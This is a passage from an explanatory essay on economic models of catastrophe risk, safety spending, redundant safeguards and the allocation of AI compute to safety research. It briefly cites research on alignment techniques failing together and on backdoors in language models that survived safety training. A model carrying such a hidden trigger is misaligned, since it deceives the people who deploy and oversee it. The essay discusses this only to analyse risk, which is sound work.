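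In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until about year 100, and the hazard grows by 2 percent a year to roughly 0.18 percent. The hazard then falls, eventually by 0.4 percent a year, which halves it about every 170 years. The share of potential output that people consume shrinks by 1.2 percent a year in the long run, halving about every 58 years. Consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year, because potential output grows faster than the share falls. The chance of long-run survival, measured from the present, is about 65 percent.

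This planner discounts the future at an ordinary rate and has no special concern for distant generations, so the later fall in risk doesn't require a change in values. It requires that the planner correctly weigh costs and benefits for the whole world, and that safety spending remain effective as it approaches total output.

### The threshold at γ = 1

Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. The reason is the condition C × u′(C) = βδv, whose left side is C^(1 − γ) with the utility function that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use.

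When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and the value of the future, v, cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), where ρ is the discount rate. Once v levels off, the hazard must fall in proportion to C^(1 − γ), where C is consumption. Consumption grows exponentially, so the hazard shrinks exponentially and the cumulative hazard stays finite.

When γ is below 1, utility has no ceiling, and v grows like C^(1 − γ). Both sides of the tradeoff then grow together, and the hazard settles at a constant level. People can always afford more safety, but they also continue to want more consumption. When γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, so slowly that the total hazard over time is infinite.

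The discount rate does not affect whether a society is above or below the threshold. More patience lowers the hazard, but when γ is below 1, no positive discount rate brings it to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values of γ above 1, partly because these produce the interesting results and partly because they match several published estimates.

The threshold matters less over any period that people could plan for. If γ is 0.5 and the other parameters are as in the simulation, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, which leaves less than a 1 percent chance of surviving a thousand years. But if β is 87 instead of 2, the hazard settles at about 0.006 percent a year, and civilisation could expect to last some 17,000 years. So safety technology can matter more than γ over the next 10,000 years, even though γ alone determines the outcome over infinite time.

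### One estimate for β

The value of 87 for the exponent β is based on Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what $400 billion would achieve over a decade. To convert that cost into a share of consumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with world consumption of $72.5 trillion a year, growing at 2 percent and discounted at 5 percent. Ten years of consumption then have a present value of about $626 trillion, and $400 billion is 0.064 percent of that. The exponent must therefore satisfy 0.99936^β = 0.946.

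The calculation uses only the proportional fall in risk, about 5.4 percent, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't have to take a position on whether Shulman and Thornley's starting risk of 1.85 percent is right. They do have to trust Shulman and Thornley's estimate of what the money would achieve, such as the extent to which better disease monitoring would help authorities contain an engineered pandemic.

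Aschenbrenner and Trammell also conclude that returns to safety spending must diminish somewhere. If the first 0.064 percent of consumption removes 5.4 percent of the risk, later spending cannot keep reducing risk at that rate, because it would soon remove more than 100 percent of it. They say this holds even if the estimate is wrong by three orders of magnitude, but the margin is smaller. The percentage cut in risk is about 85 times the percentage cut in consumption, so overestimating the effect by a factor of 100 would undo the argument.

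The simulation sets β to 2, although the calibration gives 87. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the lower value so that the hazard would turn at about year 100 and the curve would be easy to see. The choice has a large effect on the budget. The table applies the model's formulas to three values of β, with the other simulation parameters unchanged. The calibration would give the middle value if the $400 billion were a tenth as effective.

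| β | Risk removed by $400 billion | Best safety share today | Hazard today at that share, per year | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 0 | 0.11% | 65% |
| 8.5 | 0.54% | about 7.5% | 0.06% | about 94% |
| 87 | 5.4% | about 3.5% | 0.005% | above 99% |

With β at 87, the first dollar of safety spending already pays for itself in 1949, so the period without safety spending is over before the simulation begins. At this β, the best budget today is about $2.5 trillion a year. For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent around $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They consider this far too low for their purposes because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety work done for other reasons.

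The budget rises and then falls as β increases, as it does with the effectiveness parameter in Jones's model, and for the same reason. The simulation's 65 percent chance of survival comes from a β about one-fortieth of the calibrated value, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a forecast.

### An unlimited return on the first dollar

A long period with no safety spending does not match history well. Safety spending has risen from almost nothing over the past century, and the hazard has arguably risen too. On the main curve the two cannot rise together, because the hazard starts to fall as soon as spending starts.

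Trammell and Aschenbrenner trace the problem to the finite return on the first dollar. In an appendix they multiply the hazard rate by an extra term:

δ = δ̄A^α x^β × (1 − s^b)/(1 − s)

Here b is a number between 0.5 and 1 (written ε in the paper). The term equals 1 at zero spending, but its slope there is infinite, because s^b rises vertically from zero when b is below 1. With β at 2 and b at 0.6, giving up the first 0.01 percent of consumption cuts the hazard by 0.4 percent, about twenty times as much as on the main curve. Giving up 1 percent cuts it by 7 percent, compared with 2 percent on the main curve.

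The planner now spends something from the start, provided that civilisation is worth preserving. At first, spending grows too slowly to offset more dangerous technology, so the hazard rises before it falls. Both spending and the hazard change smoothly. This pattern depends on choosing b correctly. If the first dollars reduce the hazard too much, it falls from the start. Some other curves with an infinite initial slope would make the planner cut consumption sharply at once.

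At the other end, where nearly everything goes to safety, the extra term approaches the constant b, so the long-run growth rates of consumption, safety spending and the hazard are the same as on the main curve. But with the simulation's parameters, an extra term of 0.6 leaves the hazard about 10 percent lower and consumption about 23 percent higher at any late date, because the planner uses most of the improvement in safety technology to increase consumption.

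The modified curve also illustrates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning that their calibration cannot show whether the elasticity is constant. Shulman and Thornley's estimate fits the main curve with β at 87. It fits the modified curve equally well with β at only 2, if b is about 0.4, a little below the range that Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow. Both curves imply the same effect from spending $400 billion. But spending 1 percent of consumption would remove 58 percent of the hazard under the main curve and only 17 percent under the modified curve.

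### Objections to the hazard equation

The original paper's conclusions depend heavily on the exponents, which nobody has data to estimate. Commenters on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of that paper, were wary for this reason. One was glad that someone had worked through a simple model but thought that readers "probably shouldn't use [it] to influence our beliefs very much". The thread also includes a question about the timescale, since the graphs span hundreds of years while people who discuss AI risk mostly think in terms of 20 to 100. The 2024 simulation still covers 400 years. With growth at 2 percent a year, the hazard peaks after about 25 years and then takes centuries to decline.

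The exponents may also change. Safety technology could be weak today and much stronger later, for instance if mature AI systems became good at preventing accidents and attacks. Someone who measured ε and k now might find ε far larger than k and wrongly conclude that catastrophe is unavoidable. Societies can also move production toward safer goods, which lowers ε without more safety spending. Even perfect data on the past would therefore not be enough to determine the exponents a century from now.

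Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer part of this in an appendix that drops the assumption of constant elasticities. They allow any smooth hazard function with non-increasing returns to safety, provided that the hazard responds at least as strongly to the share consumed as to technology. They also allow new technologies to lower the hazard. They show that when γ is above 1 and consumption grows without limit, the hazard must fall to zero, because otherwise people would have ever more reason to give up consumption they hardly value. But it may fall too slowly for long-run survival. In a separate example in the same appendix, redundant safeguards fail independently and long-run survival is possible.

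These general results still exclude a risk floor, because one of their conditions is that the hazard falls to zero when consumption does, so a large enough sacrifice can remove all of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner put natural and other unavoidable risk into the discount rate, where it makes the planner less patient but does not lower the modelled chance of survival. This is harmless for natural risk, which the estimate they cite puts below one in 870,000 a year. An AI hazard that no spending could remove might be far larger, and it would rule out long-run survival.

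The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum post on his work, Thorstad regards the original model as the best argument that risk is high now and will later fall. But he objects that consumption drives the hazard in that model, while in practice the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their new model is robust to this criticism because technology enters the hazard function directly. The reply is only partly convincing. In the new model β is greater than α, so a society can always offset a more dangerous technology by holding consumption steady and putting the extra output into safety. Much of the dispute is about whether that is true of the most dangerous technologies.

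The 2024 version also covers transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. With no safety policy, faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If ζ is exactly 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed. Once the planner is spending on safety, the cut-off rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation, because faster progress leads the planner to take more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their equation exaggerates this effect because it treats one safety measure as protecting against all current experiments at once. That assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new pathogens but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy.

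The December 2025 version shifts its focus to the growth rate that minimises total risk, but keeps the argument that wealth makes people willing to pay for safety. It concludes that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and that below it, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the risk-minimising rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

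The newsletter presents this as a case against slowing down in general. The 2024 version is more careful. Its policy results assume that governments respond to danger as the planner would, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley consider actual policy far from optimal. They also give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress, and speeding up technology can reduce the chance of survival from a positive number to zero. They state that their argument gives no reason to avoid regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes the world safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

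## Redundant safeguards and the chance of surviving forever

The curves so far describe the overall effect of safety spending but not how it works. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive a curve from a mechanism in which several safeguards protect each dangerous activity, the safeguards fail independently, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. The derivation produces an exponential curve and shows which assumption the exponential depends on.

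### From independent safeguards to an exponential

If n safeguards each fail independently with probability q, they all fail with probability q^n = e^(−n ln(1/q)). This is the exponential curve with a = ln(1/q) per safeguard, which is 0.69 for a safeguard that fails half the time and 2.30 for one that fails a tenth of the time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the idea to a whole economy. Each unit of consumption has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given period if nothing protects it. People consume Ax and put the remaining A(1 − x) into safety goods, so each unit of consumption gets (1 − x)/x units of protection. One unit of protection multiplies the risk by q. The world survives the period if none of the Ax units causes a catastrophe, which has probability

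(1 − pq^((1 − x)/x))^(Ax)

As the period shrinks toward zero, the hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄Axe^(−b(1 − x)/x)

where δ̄ is the hazard from one unprotected unit of consumption and b is ln(1/q). (This b is unrelated to the exponent b in the modified curve of the previous section.)

Giving up consumption lowers this hazard both by reducing dangerous activity and by giving each remaining unit more protection. Suppose q is 0.1. If people give up half of their potential consumption, each remaining unit has one safeguard, and the hazard falls to 5 percent of its starting level. If they give up three-quarters, each remaining unit has three safeguards, and the hazard falls to 0.025 percent. On Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main curve, with β at 2, the same sacrifices reduce it to 25 percent and 6.25 percent.

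At small budgets, the two curves are nearly the same. Giving up the first 1 percent of consumption cuts the hazard by about (1 + b) percent on this curve and by about β percent on the main curve. Shulman and Thornley's estimate, which gave a β of 87, therefore gives a b of about 86. This value can represent many cheap, unreliable safeguards as well as a single one that fails with probability e^(−86), which is hard to believe in. For example, a safeguard that costs 1 percent as much as the consumption it protects would fail 42 percent of the time.

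The planner's condition has the same form as before, except that the constant elasticity β becomes 1 + b/x:

C^(1 − γ) = (1 + b/x)δv

The elasticity now rises as the share consumed falls, so safety spending keeps its power at very large budgets. To find the long-run path, substitute the hazard rate into this condition. The value of the future, v, levels off when γ is above 1. Apart from some slow-moving terms in x, the condition then requires A^γe^(−b/x) to stay constant. Since A grows at rate g, b/x must increase by γg every year, and the share consumed approaches

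x = b/(γgt)

The hazard rate is roughly proportional to Ae^(−b/x), which now behaves like A^(1 − γ), so it falls at rate g(γ − 1).

With growth of 2 percent and γ at 1.5, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.4 percent in the main simulation. People also give up less consumption. The share they consume roughly halves between year 1,000 and year 2,000, whereas in the main simulation it halves about 17 times. The planner uses the better safety technology both to lower the hazard faster and to let people consume more.

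The size of this advantage depends on β. The hazard falls more slowly on the main curve for any β, but when β is 87 rather than 2, it falls by 0.98 percent a year, almost as fast as with redundant safeguards. On both curves the planner spends nothing at first, because the first dollar has only a finite return.

### When safeguards fail together

The exponential fall in risk as safeguards are added depends on the safeguards failing independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extreme cases. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that chance is one in ten, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

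Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability κ some common cause disables every safeguard at once, and that otherwise they fail independently with probability q. The hazard with n safeguards is then

δ = κδ₀ + (1 − κ)δ₀e^(−an)

This is the exponential with a floor, where the removable share φ equals 1 − κ. Jones's baseline, in which half the risk is removable, corresponds to a common cause that would defeat every safeguard half the time.

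The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that common cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025), Harry Jones of NASA's Ames Research Center estimates that common causes account for about a tenth of all failures and finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually brings little improvement.

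The formula gives the same result. If each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, κ is 1 percent. Two safeguards then fail together 1.8 percent of the time, three 1.07 percent, and ten 1.00 percent. If failures were fully independent, three safeguards would all fail 0.1 percent of the time.

The figure of a tenth comes from engineered hardware, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems behave as intended) against seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively conclude that many of the failure conditions are shared across techniques. For instance, several techniques could fail at once if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, or if developers were unwilling to accept the loss of performance that safety requires. Their analysis is theoretical and does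 not estimate κ, but they cite one experiment in which three standard kinds of safety training, used together, failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a specific trigger in the prompt sets off.

Correlation creates a floor under the risk only when a single cause can defeat every safeguard. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) studies an entity that survives as long as one of its copies does, which leads to the same mathematics. In one example, a fraction r of the copies always survive or fail together, while the rest are independent. Each added copy then does only 1 − r times as much good on average, but the risk still falls exponentially toward zero.

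Suppose that safeguards fail independently but nobody knows their shared failure probability q, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The average of q^n over those values is 1/(n + 1), so ten safeguards all fail with probability 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if each were known to fail half the time. To someone setting this year's budget, risk appears to follow a power law with k equal to 1. But risk still falls exponentially at whatever the true q is, so adding a safeguard every year leaves some chance of surviving forever, whereas a true power law with that exponent would leave none.

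Spending can lower κ as well as add safeguards. Harry Jones recommends components with different technologies and manufacturers, physical separation, and no shared power or control. Dung and Mai likewise argue that research should often favour a technique that fails under different conditions from the others over one that fails less often. An estimate of the floor that assumes money buys more of the same safeguards may therefore be too high if it buys different kinds. External events and shared vulnerabilities can still defeat diverse safeguards.

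### When the total hazard stays finite

Surviving forever is possible only if the cumulative hazard X is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. A rate that falls like 1/t is just too slow, because it adds the same amount to X every time t doubles. A rate that falls like 1/t^m with m above 1 adds less with each doubling, and X stays finite.

The table applies this test to four spending paths, holding the baseline danger δ₀ fixed. The exponential curve is δ₀e^(−az). The power law is δ₀(1 + z)^(−k), with spending scaled to simplify the formula. Time t is in years.

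| Spending z at time t | X on the exponential curve | X on the power law | X with a fixed positive floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Logarithmic growth, λ ln(1 + t) | δ₀/(aλ − 1) if aλ > 1, otherwise infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Linear growth, λt | δ₀/(aλ) | δ₀/(λ(k − 1)) if k > 1, otherwise infinite | infinite |
| Exponential growth, e^(gt) − 1 | less than δ₀/(ag) | δ₀/(kg) | infinite |

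Constant spending succeeds only where a finite budget removes the risk completely. The logistic curve has an exponential tail, so its results match those in the exponential column.

On the exponential curve, there is a chance of surviving forever even if spending grows only logarithmically. Setting z = λ ln(1 + t) turns the hazard rate δ₀e^(−az) into δ₀(1 + t)^(−aλ), and the total hazard over all time is finite if aλ is above 1. If society adds one safeguard each time the elapsed time doubles, the total is finite as long as each safeguard fails less than half the time. Sandberg and Armstrong prove the equivalent rule for backup copies.

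Linear growth in the number of safeguards is much faster than needed for a chance of surviving forever. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks 2008) considers data stored on hard drives that each fail within a year with probability 0.5. If the owner adds one drive a year and rebuilds any that fail, the data have a 28.9 percent chance of lasting forever, and almost all of the risk is in the first few years. The best path in the redundancy model also belongs in the linear-growth row, because safeguards per unit of consumption eventually increase by γg/b each year.

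Under the power law, logarithmic growth in spending never gives a positive chance of surviving forever, because the hazard falls only as a power of ln t. Linear growth does so only if k is above 1, meaning that doubling spending more than halves the risk. But if an economy grows at a steady rate and spends a constant share of its income on safety, that spending grows exponentially. Even if k is only 0.1, with growth of 2 percent a year and a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year, X is 0.5 and the chance of surviving forever is 61 percent.

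That result requires endless exponential growth. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that, because of the speed of light, the number of physical copies can grow no faster than the cube of time. If the same limit applied to safety spending, the power law would converge only if k were above one-third, while the exponential curve would still converge easily. The 61 percent figure also depends on one safety measure being able to protect any amount of activity. In the redundancy model, every unit of consumption needs its own safeguards, so a constant share of income buys no extra protection per unit as the economy grows.

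Even if X is finite, it can be large enough to make surviving forever unlikely. If X grows without limit, the probability of surviving forever is zero, but the risk can take a very long time to accumulate. With a baseline hazard of 0.1 percent a year and aλ exactly 1, X grows without limit, but the chance of survival stays above 50 percent for e^693 years, or about 10^301. With the same baseline hazard, a power law with k = 0.5, and spending that grows by one unit a year, it stays above 50 percent for about 120,000 years.

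### A permanent floor

If the hazard recurs, unlike the one-time risk in Jones's model, a fixed positive floor makes catastrophe certain eventually on any spending path. With a floor of 0.01 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to 50 percent after about 6,900 years and to 1 percent after 46,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, which would keep the chance of survival above 50 percent for at least 600,000 years.

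A modest κ is enough to produce such a floor. If the hazard without safeguards is 0.1 percent a year, a common cause that defeats all of them one time in ten leaves a hazard of 0.01 percent a year. Eubanks concludes more generally that lasting survival requires eliminating every constant probability of total destruction, so that only declining ones remain. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest a partial remedy for failures within the backup system itself, such as an error in detecting lost copies. Several independent systems can manage the copies, with a further system to replace any that fail. A common cause from outside could still defeat all of these systems at once.

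Adding a common cause to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's redundancy equation reverses its conclusion about survival. The hazard becomes

δ = δ̄Ax(κ + (1 − κ)e^(−b(1 − x)/x))

However much protection people buy, each unit of consumption still carries a hazard of κδ̄, so only lower consumption can reduce this part of the total hazard. One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's general results then implies that consumption stops growing at a finite level and the hazard settles above zero. With their simulation's parameters and κ at 1 percent, the planner lets consumption rise to about 48 times today's level and holds it there. The hazard is then about 0.05 percent a year, and the chance of surviving roughly 1,300 years is 50 percent.

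In this version, better safeguards that cut κ by a factor of a thousand lower the final hazard only about tenfold, because the planner uses most of the gain to raise consumption.

The result also depends on danger accumulating over time. If danger instead comes with each advance, which Gan calls step hazard, a finite number of advances produces a finite total hazard even if each advance carries some minimum hazard.

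### Why a discounting planner barely notices

A planner with an ordinary discount rate has little reason to care whether X is finite. If each year of civilisation is equally good, the value of the future is proportional to 1/(ρ + δ), where ρ is the discount rate and δ is the permanent hazard. A hazard of 0.01 percent lowers that value by only 0.5 percent when ρ is 2 percent, but by 9 percent when ρ is 0.1 percent and by half when ρ is 0.01 percent.

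Most of the difference between a finite and an infinite total hazard lies in the distant future. At a 2 percent discount rate, everything after year 500 contributes less than one part in 20,000 of the total value. The planner would still pay to lower the hazard now, since that protects the next few decades, but whether the hazard has a floor barely changes this year's best budget.

Someone who gives distant generations the same weight as present ones would rank the curves very differently. To them, learning whether the risk has a floor, and whether more diverse safeguards could lower it, may be worth more than a large increase in spending along a known curve.

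### Rising danger

The convergence table assumes that the baseline danger stays fixed. If technology makes the danger grow at rate d per year, every condition becomes stricter.

On the exponential curve, logarithmic growth in spending is no longer enough, whatever the value of λ. Linear growth is enough only if aλ is greater than d. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard without safety spending rises by 2 percent a year. If each safeguard fails half the time, society must add more than one every 35 years, because adding exactly one every 35 years would only hold the hazard constant.

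If danger grows exponentially at rate d, linear growth in safety spending always fails under the power law. Exponential growth in spending works only if kg is greater than d, where k is the power-law exponent and g is the growth rate of spending. If danger grows as fast as spending, k therefore has to be above 1. With k at 0.1 and both growing at 2 percent a year, the chance of surviving forever is zero, compared with 61 percent if danger is constant, and the chance of having survived falls below 50 percent after about 145 years. Raising the share of the economy spent on safety can help only for a while, because safety spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. Survival remains possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model because people also limit the dangerous consumption.

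A floor on annual risk that rises with the danger is a near-term problem. If it starts at 0.01 percent and grows by 2 percent a year, the chance of survival falls to one half after about 250 years, compared with 6,900 years if the floor stays fixed.

The conditions tighten less when danger grows more slowly. If the baseline hazard grows like (1 + t)^p, the total hazard over all time is finite only if aλ exceeds 1 + p for logarithmic spending on the exponential curve, or k exceeds 1 + p for linear spending on the power law. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, safety measures on a fixed timetable multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2), so the total is finite only if p is below 1.

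When the planner can respond, technology that grows too slowly threatens survival, because people never get rich enough to buy sufficient safety. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, it must grow faster than t⁵ for long-run survival on the main curve with the simulation's parameters. With independent redundant safeguards and the same γ, growth faster than t² is enough.

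## Compute shares and diminishing research returns: Gan's 2026 models

In the redundancy model, society must pay for its safeguards again every period. Knowledge lasts longer, so safety research done this year also lowers the hazard in later years. Li Gan built a model around this idea and used it in four papers in late 2026. Its safety budget is a share of an AI company's compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the company's AI systems.

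Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides this compute among customers, capability research (which produces stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its compute doubles every six months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

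### From compute to hazard

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the hazard rate is

δ = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

where the bracket is the hazard without any safety knowledge. It rises steeply as models become more capable. The factor e^(−S) is an ordinary exponential, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Each month, S grows by σ × y(s), where s is now the share of compute that goes to safety research and

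y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05)

At the reference share of 5 percent, y is 1, so σ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at that share. Gan uses a value of 0.086. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so the company must quadruple its share to double that half.

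If the share stays constant for t months, S is σt × y(s). At a given capability and pace of development, safety knowledge then multiplies the hazard by

e^(−σt/2) × e^(−(σt/2)√(s/0.05))

The first factor is the free learning, which depends only on time. The second is the effect of dedicated compute. The table shows the formula's results after one year.

| Safety share of compute | Learning, relative to the 5 percent share | Hazard after a year, relative to no knowledge | Elasticity of hazard to the safety share |
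|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 36% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 29% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 21% | 0.52 |
| 40% | 1.91 | 14% | 0.73 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 6% | 1.16 |

Returns to safety compute diminish quickly. Doubling safety's share of compute from the reference level of 5 percent to 10 percent raises learning by about a fifth, and moving all compute into safety, a twentyfold increase, multiplies learning by only 2.74.

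The marginal return on dedicated safety compute is infinite at zero, because the slope of a square root is infinite there. If a company has no dedicated safety compute, setting aside 0.01 percent of its compute for a year lowers the hazard at the end of that year by 2.3 percent. Adding the same amount to a 5 percent share lowers it by only 0.05 percent.

### Between an exponential and a power law

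The elasticity in the table comes from taking the logarithm of the hazard and differentiating it with respect to the logarithm of s:

η = (σt/4) × √(s/0.05)

After a year at the reference share, the elasticity is 12 × 0.086/4, or about 0.26. Quadrupling the safety share doubles it. The elasticity would quadruple on a plain exponential curve and stay the same on a power law.

Each successive doubling of the share removes a larger fraction of the remaining hazard. Going from 5 to 10 percent removes 19 percent, from 10 to 20 removes 26 percent, and from 20 to 40 removes 35 percent. A power law that matched the first doubling would remove 19 percent each time, while a matching exponential would remove 19, 35 and 58 percent.

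Near zero spending, the curve resembles a power law in that some dedicated spending is always worthwhile if lowering the hazard has any value, and an exponential in that the hazard stays finite when spending is zero. The policies that Gan compares in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* stay away from this end of the curve because they keep at least 5 percent of compute in safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan also considers a pause in which all compute serves customers, so only the free half of learning continues.

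The elasticity also grows in proportion to time, reaching 0.52 after two years at the reference share, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without a date. In this model, doubling the length of a research programme doubles the knowledge it produces, while doubling its share of compute increases that knowledge by only about a fifth.

In Gan's main model, learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, not the amount. At a constant 5 percent share, the hazard at a given capability therefore falls only because time passes. Safety compute doubles every six months at that share, and the hazard falls by 40 percent over the same period, so someone who compared the two over time could mistake the relationship for a power law with an elasticity of 0.75.

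### A judgment about a pause

Most of the scenario's targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation that the forecasting group published in August 2026. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about pauses agreed between countries, separates the group's judgments from Gan's own assumptions. The group supplies the 18 months, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a chance of about 40 percent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The free half of learning and the square root are Gan's assumptions.

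To find σ, Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. During the pause, compute stops growing and the safety share stays at 5 percent. Development then follows its full-speed path, protected by an extra year of knowledge. A 75 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk is 0.511, so σ must satisfy

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ + 1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

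The first term, the danger during the pause, is only 0.018 because the first model is not very dangerous. The solution is σ = 0.086, which depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two guesses about risk.

The fit provides no information about the returns to compute, because the safety share stays at 5 percent throughout the pause, and at that share y is 1 regardless of how much learning is free or how fast returns diminish. If nine-tenths of learning were free, σ would still be 0.086, but the elasticity after a year would be 0.05. If no learning were free and returns to compute were constant, the elasticity would be 1.03. The same judgments are therefore consistent with a twentyfold range in the elasticity that matters most for a budget.

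### From 75 to 51 percent

Gan's regulator tries to minimise the cumulative hazard under two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Gan chose the 11.5 percent limit as a policy setting, so the model shows how best to use a given safety budget. It does not calculate how large that budget should be, as Jones's model does.

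Suppose all the extra safety compute comes from customers. If the shares stay constant, the regulator can raise the safety share to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If the shares can change as capability rises, the best policy that Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reduces the share to 5 percent by the midpoint of capability. This policy lowers the risk to 51 percent without delaying capability, and customers lose as much as they do under constant shares.

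Early research is worth more because it protects against more of the danger. At full speed, three-quarters of that danger comes in the last three months. Customers also lose less from early research, because models are weak and compute is scarce at that stage. Part of this advantage arises because learning depends on the share of compute. If the compute-using half of learning instead grew with the square root of installed compute, the growth of compute would no longer favour early research, but the other reasons would remain.

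When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the same kind of policy lowers it to 14 percent. The risk falls by fewer percentage points than in the first case, but the policy cuts cumulative hazard by the same 49 percent, from 1.386 to 0.714 in the first case and from 0.288 to 0.148 in the second. For the lower case, Gan scales the whole hazard down and assumes that the pause would cut it in the same proportion, so σ doesn't change.

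Returns fall quickly as the safety budget grows. With constant compute shares and the safety compute taken from customer services, giving up the first 11.5 percent of services lowers cumulative hazard by 0.53. Giving up the next 23 percent lowers it by 0.33, and a further 35 percent lowers it by only 0.15, leaving a 31 percent risk of catastrophe.

These results assume that a single company follows the regulator's plan. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing labs in the same scenario. Requiring each lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by moving the rest of their compute into capability research. An estimate of safety research's effect that holds the speed of development fixed would therefore overstate how much the requirement lowers the risk.

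### Testing the learning curve and the hazard

The learning curve strongly affects where the compute for extra safety research should come from. Taking it from capability research slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but delays better services. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers is the better choice if they can use more than 63.5 percent of compute once development is finished. Customers get 95 percent in Gan's main case, so the extra compute should come from them.

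If three-quarters of learning is free, this threshold rises to 75 percent, and if nine-tenths is free, it rises to 116 percent. In the second case, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how much compute customers can use, because slowing down gives all kinds of learning more time, while extra compute helps only the part that isn't free. Weaker returns to compute also raise the threshold. With an exponent of 0.2 instead of the square root, it is 95 percent, the point where the answer changes.

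The threshold changes little when Gan constructs the hazard differently. Gan varies the share of hazard that is state hazard from a quarter to three-quarters, and the share that comes in the second half of capability from a half to nine-tenths. The threshold stays between 61.8 and 65.3 percent, and the risk under the front-loaded policy stays within half a percentage point of 51 percent.

The pause judgment has a much larger effect on the risk. The front-loaded policy leaves a 43 percent risk if the pause would lower the risk to 30 percent, and 58 percent if the pause would lower it only to 50 percent. The length of full-speed development matters even more. If it takes 36 months and still carries a 75 percent risk, the policy leaves only 25 percent, because knowledge has twice as long to build up.

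Gan also considers a regulator that must choose a constant safety share before learning how productive research is. With an 11.5 percent budget paid by customers, the regulator chooses a share of 14.5 percent. In the baseline, this share removes 37 percent of the cumulative hazard. If research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger is the same, the share removes 12 percent of the hazard and lowers the risk only from 98 to 97 percent.

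Yet the best share is almost the same in both cases. More safety research always helps and the budget limits how much the regulator can buy, so the regulator spends the whole budget either way. This robustness applies only to dividing a fixed budget. If the size of the budget must also be decided, a fourfold difference in productivity matters a great deal. The choice of share is less robust if safety research also speeds up capability. Not knowing in advance whether it does can raise risk by up to 5.9 percentage points.

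The baseline also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the final model instead stays as dangerous as it was at completion, except for the protection that further knowledge brings, the 14.5 percent share leaves a 99 percent risk. The hazard would still fall exponentially after completion, because knowledge keeps growing and Gan's model has no lower limit on the hazard. At the reference share, the total hazard after completion equals about 11.6 months of exposure at the completion-date rate.

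### Keeping both a hazard cap and a deadline

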